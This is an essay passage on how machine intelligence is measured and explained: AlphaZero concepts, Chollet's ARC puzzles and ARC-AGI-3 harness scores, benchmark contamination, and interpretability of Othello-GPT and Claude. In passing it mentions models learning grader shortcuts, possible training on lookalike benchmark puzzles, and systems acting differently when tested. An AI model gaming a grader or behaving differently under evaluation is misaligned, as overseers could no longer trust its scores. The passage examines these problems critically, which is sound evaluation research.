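They first looked for concepts inside the network. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal states, so that one can score any position by how far its state points that way. To find a direction v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ is the network's state at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ its state at the same point in a rejected one, they required

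v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, and among the directions that satisfied this they chose one with few large components. (For plans whose purpose is to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) A direction of this kind stands for something that increases when AlphaZero's plan goes ahead.

Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished version about the concept's positions, and trained it on examples. They kept the concept only if this training improved the early version's choices in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining direction better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, and dropped the 27% that failed this test.

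Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. The grandmasters then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
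| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out better.

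Schut and colleagues reasonably call this a proof of concept, since there were only four players and no comparison group studied other AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for odd moves, although players this strong already do that. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, so if the grandmasters learned the concepts, they did so from examples rather than from a stated theory.

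The experiment measured learning by asking the players to predict AlphaZero's moves, and playing well in these positions means choosing those same moves. According to the argument about Deep Blue, someone who can't play as well as the machine can't predict it fully. The grandmasters still can't match AlphaZero's play or predict it fully, but in a few kinds of position they seem to have improved at both together.

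## The ARC puzzles: measuring how efficiently a system learns

AlphaZero needed millions of games against itself to master chess. A grandmaster may play some thousands in a lifetime and would lose to AlphaZero, but he learns far more from each game. Elo ratings don't measure this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that this difference is what matters. He proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure this.

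### Buying skill

Chollet starts from the idea that a developer can give a system skill at any task she knows about in advance, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying training data. His extreme case is a program that stores situations together with good responses. In a new situation, it gives the response stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, since a computer can generate practice situations without limit. More data would make it better only at that game.

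People have to learn chess for themselves, so playing it well is better evidence of general ability in a person than in Deep Blue. Chollet concludes that doing a task well is enough to show intelligence in a machine only if the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

His definition averages the following quantity over a chosen range of tasks, with weights for how much we value each task:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

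Chollet measures the last three terms relative to the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the fraction of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the amount of relevant new information the system takes in while practising, divided by the program's length. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the program that someone would still have to write if they had the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If the practice examples already cover everything in the test, this fraction is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score.

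Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, so a measure of skill alone, such as a chess rating, would be the same for both. The task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both systems start with prior knowledge of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 0.8, the first scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the second scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. The doubt seems reasonable, since an old judge may learn new things slowly and still reason better about a hard case than colleagues who learn faster.

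### Legg and Hutter's definition

An earlier mathematical definition makes no correction for how a system got its skill. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of informal definitions into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a sum:

intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ), over all environments μ

The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a similar rule for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one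 with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. We consider this the intelligent answer, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

Nobody can compute this score. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the sum as a purely theoretical definition and offers a substitute for testing real agents. Chollet's formula uses the same kind of program length, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

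*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further objections. The score depends on the programming language used to measure the programs. And although almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, the score depends almost entirely on those that need fewer.

Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings, so their definition is the constitutive reading in mathematical form. They don't tell the agent which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn, but its designers may build in as much knowledge as they like without lowering its score. Chollet's definition counts that knowledge against the system. To apply it, we need to know what the system started with and how much it has practised, which is evidence about its origin as well as its behaviour.

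He also rejects a single scale for all possible agents, because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. He proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that people can do.

### A puzzle in words

Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Here is a very easy puzzle of the same kind.

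In the first example, the grid is a single row of seven cells, with red in cell 1 and blue in cell 5. In the output, red has moved to cell 4 and blue has stayed put. Perhaps red moves three cells to the right, or always goes to cell 4, or moves until it touches blue. In the second example, red starts in cell 7 and blue is in cell 2. Red ends up in cell 3, which fits only the last rule.

The test grid is a column of seven cells, with red at the top and blue at the bottom. Neither example had a column, but most people will put red in the sixth cell, just above blue. A program that handled only "blue is to the right" and "blue is to the left" would fit both examples but fail the test. The generalisation difficulty is what one would have to add to that program for it to solve the test.

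The solver needs to know that coloured shapes are objects, that they persist when they move and that they stop on contact. Chollet limited the required knowledge to ideas like these, along with small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals, because some developmental psychologists think people are born with this knowledge. The solver gets three tries to produce the whole grid exactly. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't solve them and write the answers into a program.

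### From 20% to 99.9%

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews the early results. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew larger. In 2024, competitors raised the best competition score to 53.5% by letting a model adjust its parameters on each puzzle's examples before it answered. Late that year, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also did much better than earlier language models.

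The Foundation, which Chollet had set up with Mike Knoop, released a harder version in March 2025. People spent an average of about five minutes on each new puzzle, compared with thirty seconds on each old one. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

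The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each level builds on the one before. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so there is no penalty for thinking time. A machine's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful person takes to finish it and a is the number the machine takes. The score is capped for machines that beat the person by a wide margin. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more.

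| Version | Early score | High score by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, competition winner, 2020 | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3.0%, o3, May 2025 | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The 0.5% comes from the paper's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at the benchmark's launch, when the Foundation compared machines with the second-best of ten people. By either score, the models had barely got past the introductory levels. The Foundation stops a run once it has taken five times as many actions as a person, so every completed level is worth at least 4%.

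Scores then rose very quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A machine that finished every level of every game with 3.6 times the human number of actions would also score about 7.7%, so Alberto is wrong to infer from the last figure that GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer than one game in ten. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, got its two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in September. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), dated 28 October, still gives the same scores.

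The Foundation ran these tests itself on 55 games that it keeps private, though it has to send them to the companies' servers. It guards another 55 more closely and uses them for its competition. When it says that people solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so Alberto overstates human performance when he claims that people reliably score above 90%.

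Astra still costs much more per game than a human tester. Its two runs cost $26,098 and $18,817, or about $475 and $340 a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts a human tester's fee at about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game completed.

### Does a better harness reveal ability or add it?

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model, keeps its records and turns its replies into actions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations to make room. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists the harness used for each score.

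| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. In the standard harness, it also scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which it keeps.

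OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

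Researchers call this kind of work elicitation, which means getting a system to show the most it can do. Low scores are hard to interpret because they may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. The 13.3% accurately recorded performance under one set of conditions but was a poor guide to competence. But a better harness might also supply ability that the model lacks, in which case the high score would overstate the model's competence.

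Chollet's formula offers a way to tell the two apart. Information about the games counts as prior knowledge, so a harness that contains hints increases the denominator as well as the skill. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games. They preserve what the model has worked out for itself, just as the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. I therefore think these settings mostly revealed ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet similarly ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use.

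A second check is to keep the harness and change the model. If a weak model also does well, the harness probably explains most of the high score. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning kept and old moves summarised, scored 38.3% on the public games. Astra scored 99.9% with similar settings on the harder private games. So the harness alone can't explain Astra's score, and TNW's headline goes too far. TNW is right, though, that people should not have compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Decoder's headline makes a similar mistake by comparing 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the private ones.

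A program can also score some points without a language model. The winning program in a 2025 trial competition used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

A third check is to try the harness on games its designers haven't seen. The Foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game is on the Foundation's list of the three that the researchers worked from, so the harness seems to have carried over to one new game but not the other. The Foundation, however, concludes that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

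ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

The line between the two shifts over time, because developers build successful harness ideas into later models. People first used prompts to get models to write out their reasoning, and companies later trained models such as o1 to do it unprompted. In that case, finding out what models could do under the right conditions helped developers make models that could do it without those conditions.

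### A test that a program can grade

Testing also leads to ability through training. If a program can mark the answers, developers can use the test, or one like it, to train a model by reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a puzzle, and the program gives 1 point to each of the two right attempts and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.25. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely, in proportion to 0.75 (their score minus the average), and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Over many thousands of puzzles, the model becomes more likely to reason in ways that lead to right answers.

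Whoever writes the marking program doesn't need to know how to solve the puzzles. For ARC's original puzzles, the program only compares the submitted grid with the correct one, cell by cell. Here, knowledge of intelligence that consists only of recognising success is enough to produce more success, without a theory of how to achieve it. I think this is the clearest reason why measuring ability and creating it go together in AI today.

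The training strengthens whatever the marking program accepts, including shortcuts. Similarly, von Osten rewarded Hans with carrots for the right number of taps, and Hans learned to watch the questioner's head to know when to stop.

A benchmark also loses value as evidence once developers train on tasks like those in it. Chollet foresaw this in 2019 and tried to write puzzles that would be hard to mass-produce. By 2026 the Foundation thought this defence had failed. A developer could ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, deliberately or not.

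Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colours for these numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC. But knowing the colour code does not help solve a secret puzzle, which makes this only weak evidence that training on lookalike puzzles explains the scores.

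The same doubt applies to the third version's public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that models able to write programs scored near the maximum on all 25. The experimenters removed the benchmark's name and the games' labels, but warn that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

Programming has a better-documented case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests decide whether the change works. According to the research institute Epoch AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026), OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and declared that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and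 at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions.

These two faults make each other worse. A model that solves a problem in its own way may fail an unfair test, while one that has memorized the original programmers' solution will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization.

### What Astra's score shows

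ARC Prize calls Astra a step change. In the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, praising how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

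ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of life has neither. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it hasn't raised its standard in response to Astra's results.

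Some critics doubt even the narrower claim that high scorers are good at learning unfamiliar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. Guanghan Ning tested it on his own private set of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game built from common elements, but scored below the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this type, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true. Nobody has published a comparable outside test of Astra.

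A more basic difficulty is that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. Actions measure only the experience a player gains during the game, but Chollet's own formula also counts what the player knew beforehand. In 2019 Chollet wrote that developers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. A language model has read a large part of the internet, and may have practised on thousands of similar games. The formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, so general reading adds little to the denominator, but practice on similar games could add a great deal. No one can work out the denominator without knowing how OpenAI trained Astra. The 99.9% shows that Astra learns these games in fewer moves than most people, but not how much of the learning it had done before it played them.

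ARC Prize is now looking for ways to test open-ended invention. A program can check whether a player has won a game, but writing one that recognises a good new idea will be much harder.

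## Looking inside language models, and what that knowledge lets people build

Astra's scores on the ARC games show how few moves it needed, but not what happened inside the model as it chose them. A company can record every number its model computes, but the numbers have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they stand for, which they call mechanistic interpretability. If this work can show whether a model is intelligent, behaviour is not the only evidence. Interpretability may also show engineers how to build better systems.

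### Reading a network that learned Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model's vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can move. Its training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, without the rules or any description of the board.

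The move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers left out every training game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, the figure rose only to 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games. It might have been keeping track of the board, or it might have picked up a great many correlations between moves. To find out which, the researchers trained probes, small programs used to look for information in a network's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer).

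1. Give the network the moves of a game so far and record the 512 activations at one layer.
2. Work out from the rules whether each square is black, white or empty at that point.
3. Train a probe to predict the contents of a square from the 512 numbers.
4. Test the probe on new positions, and compare it with a probe trained on a network that has learned nothing.

At the best layer, the probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. This comparison is needed because even random processing preserves some information about the moves, and a flexible probe might compute part of the board state itself.

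These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that these errors arose because Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The pattern for "mine" therefore means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed set of weights can pick out black. Linear probes trained to tell "mine", "yours" and "empty" apart were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer.

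### Changing the board inside the network

An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers check this by changing the activations and watching the output. With a linear probe, the change is a simple addition:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The direction is the one the probe found for, say, "yours", and α sets the size of the change. Suppose a network has only two activations, 2 and 1. The score for "mine" is the first minus the second, and the score for "yours" is the second minus the first, so "mine" scores 1 and "yours" scores −1. With α = 2, adding 2 × (−1, 1) changes the activations to 0 and 3, so "yours" now scores 3 and "mine" scores −3. The network then continues its computation from the altered activations.

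If Othello-GPT uses its record of the board, its predictions should now fit the altered board. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions, using a more complicated way of altering the activations. They counted every illegal move the model predicted and every legal move it missed. Measured against the altered board, the model made 2.68 errors per position before the change and 0.12 after it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Correlations between moves would hardly explain that, since no training game contained such a board. Nanda and colleagues repeated Li's first test, altering the activations by simple addition, and got 0.10 errors per position.

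Both teams altered several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that one layer may be enough to read a model's picture of the world, but that controlling it can take more, because the network builds and uses the picture across many layers.

The second step can reverse the conclusion from the first. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a single-layer version of Othello-GPT that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger models, but altering the model's internal representation of the board did not change its moves. The probe results alone would have suggested that the model used this representation to choose them.

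Even the full-sized model probably uses other methods alongside its internal board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suspect that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Altering the internal board still changed the model's moves in these positions, so the model probably uses the board there too.

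*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) warns that probing can produce spurious results. Using a different method, it found that seven language models of various designs had learned similar features of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for a network that predicted the orbits of planets accurately. When the researchers trained it further on small datasets about forces, it did not apply Newton's law of gravitation. They found this by observing how the network extrapolated, without examining its internal workings, so a well-chosen test of behaviour can also expose a shallow method.

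### A workspace of words in Claude

In Othello, researchers know from the rules what to look for, but nobody has a list of everything a chatbot can talk about. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for whatever Anthropic's Claude was ready to put into words, whether or not it did (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a question about cause and effect. If the activations at some layer changed by a tiny amount, how would the activations at the last layer change, at this point in the text and later? The researchers calculated this for 1,000 passages and took the average:

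J = average of (change at the last layer ÷ change at this layer)

J is a large table of numbers. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say. The averaging removes effects specific to one passage. Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, as "mine" does in Othello-GPT.

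One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and in its middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

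Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" already contained a little of "8", the two exchanges should have taken effect at the same layers.

The researchers also gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. So the model seems to use one representation of the language to report and reason about it, and something else to write in it. A test of Spanish based only on the model's answers would not have separated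 the two.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain has, in which a small selection of information becomes available to many processes at once. The word directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers suppressed the most active of these directions across many layers, Sonnet failed almost every two-step question but did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working.

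The lens has limits. It can show only concepts that match a single unit in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the model connects the items, and some lists make no sense. In one experiment, the researchers swapped a word such as "France" for another in sixteen kinds of question, about capitals, languages and so on, and got the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials. They also don't know what brings a concept into the workspace.

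Anthropic did this work on its own models, which outsiders can't open, but it invited experts to comment. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the finding a landmark but point to differences from the brain, which sustains a thought through loops of activity that a language model largely lacks. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Othello-GPT and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. He reports that several results held up but those on arithmetic and planning a rhyme did not, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because his team made mistakes. On the two-step questions, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts, so the Qwen results don't rule out the critic's explanation. Nanda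 is still convinced that models store intermediate steps in a space of this kind. He expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations of what a model did than at confirming them.

### The calibration argument

Someone who thinks that behaviour is the only evidence can accept all these findings. Li and colleagues identified the patterns that meant "black" by comparing them with the board, and they checked the result against the model's moves. Gurnee and colleagues defined their directions by what the model tends to say. They say a model is planning when it settles on a rhyme before writing the line, because we say the same of a poet. An internal pattern counts as a sign of planning or understanding only because somebody has tied it to behaviour in cases that people had already judged. On this argument, looking inside a model is only an indirect way of applying the judgements we already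 make about behaviour.

The argument seems right to me about where internal evidence gets its meaning, but it is also a reason for caution. In the invited commentaries, Butlin and colleagues point out that scientists developed theories of consciousness mainly to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people. Such theories can leave out conditions that every person meets and a machine may not. Signs of intelligence have the same weakness. A pattern that goes with understanding in people may do so only alongside other things people have, just as lessons with a counting frame go with arithmetic only in children.

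But behaviour need not always be the final test. People first trusted thermometers because the reading rose when things felt warmer. Now, if a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one but the thermometer shows the same temperature for both, we believe the thermometer. We can use an instrument to correct some of the judgements we used to calibrate it, as long as its readings match most of them and we can explain the exceptions.

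Lapuschkin and colleagues corrected a judgement in this way in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They studied a program that was good at recognising horses in photographs, and found which parts of each picture most influenced its decisions. Often the most influential part was a copyright notice in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The program no longer reported a horse when they removed the notice, and it reported one in a picture of a sports car when they pasted the notice onto it.

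The usual test couldn't reveal this shortcut, because the test pictures carried the same notices. The test with the sports car is behavioural too, but one could paste endless things onto a picture, and nobody would have thought to try a notice without looking at how the program worked. Inspecting the mechanism can reveal the trick a system uses, even if nobody had imagined it. Another reason to want internal evidence is that a system may act differently when people are testing it.

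### Internal criteria of understanding

In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Alex Grzankowski criticises a well-known study by Microsoft researchers that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 based on its answers. Like Block, he holds that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers, so researchers should look at what it represents and what procedures it follows. He doesn't claim to have a complete list of what intelligence requires.

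Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more specific. They distinguish three levels of understanding and say what to look for at each:

- Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that connects the different forms in which one thing appears, such as a person's name, a description and a picture.
- Understanding the state of the world requires connections between features that keep up with changing facts, as Othello-GPT's record of the board does.
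- Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that replaces a large store of memorised facts.

In 2023, Nanda and others described a small example of the third level. They trained a network to add numbers as if on a clock that restarts after 113 steps. It first memorised the sums it was trained on. Much later in training, it developed a procedure equivalent to turning a hand round a dial, which also worked for new sums.

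Beckmann and Queloz add that language models often run several quite different mechanisms side by side, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in the game. Finding an elegant procedure in a model therefore doesn't show that the model always uses it. An exam mark has a similar weakness, since a student may have understood some answers and memorised the rest.

Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* objects that looking inside achieves nothing without a clear concept of intelligence, which nobody has. It also argues that intelligence lies partly in how a system interacts with its surroundings, which a probe of the system's internals would not detect. The first objection is too demanding, because researchers don't need a definition of intelligence to recognise that a copyright notice is the wrong reason for reporting a horse. It is stronger against the three levels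 of understanding, because philosophers developed such accounts by thinking about people, and a machine that understood things in a quite different way might fail all three.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

Each of these findings is a small piece of a theory of how an intelligent system works. Some people worry that such a theory would help others build more capable systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its director, Nate Soares, explained in *2018 Update* that the institute was trying to become less confused about how advanced AI could work, and that this progress might speed up AI in general. He also thought that researchers would think more freely if they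 didn't have to decide whether each idea was safe to share.

Under the secrecy policy, outsiders could not correct the work or build on it. In 2020 MIRI reported that the research had largely failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy stopped anything dangerous from spreading or only prevented useful criticism.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan point out that a better understanding of neural networks often suggests ways to improve them. They conclude that publication should be decided case by case, depending on how much a result helps safety compared with how much it helps capability. They would publish harmless work widely and show riskier work first to a few trusted people.

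There is a strong case for openness when a claim needs checking. Nanda could test the lens on another company's model because Anthropic had sent him the paper in advance, although Hobbhahn and Chan's scheme would also allow that kind of private sharing. The main reasons for caution are that nobody can take back a published idea and that the companies best placed to use it have far more money than safety researchers.

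Hobbhahn and Chan's rule is sensible but hard to follow, because researchers have to guess what others will do with their results. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a task based on this seemingly harmless finding to learn why a rival design, the state-space model, was worse at language. Their paper *Hungry Hungry Hippos* describes a new component that fixed the weakness. A small hybrid of the state-space and standard designs predicted text slightly better than a standard model of the same size.

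### Control without capability, and capability without understanding

Other findings have given researchers more control over a model without making it more capable. Li and colleagues could steer Othello-GPT's moves by altering its internal representation of the board, but it still didn't play to win. Gurnee and colleagues used their theory to design a new kind of training. They reasoned that if a model thinks with the words it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it thinks when uninterrupted. So they trained a model to explain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same situations even without the interruption, and suppressing the new concepts in its workspace largely undid the improvement.

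Here, a finding about a model's internals led to a better-behaved model, though Nanda thinks other theories could have suggested the same training. A method that changes what a model represents internally could presumably also train it to solve problems. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work that applied a similar principle to task strategies. So researchers can sometimes learn how a model works without making models more capable, but they can't guarantee that nobody will use that knowledge to make them so.

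Capability has often grown without any such knowledge. Engineers can make a lot of progress with a measure of success and enough computing power to try things. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer of Google tested several changes to a standard component of language models and found some that worked better. He didn't explain why they worked and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Many leading models have since adopted one of them. Claude's workspace arose in training without anyone designing it, and Anthropic described it about nine months after releasing Sonnet 4.5.

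This record weakens the argument for secrecy, because withholding theory does little to slow companies that can do without it. That may change as interpretability improves. It may have contributed little so far because researchers understood little, and a theory good enough to show that a model is safe might also show how to improve it.

### AI systems that do AI research

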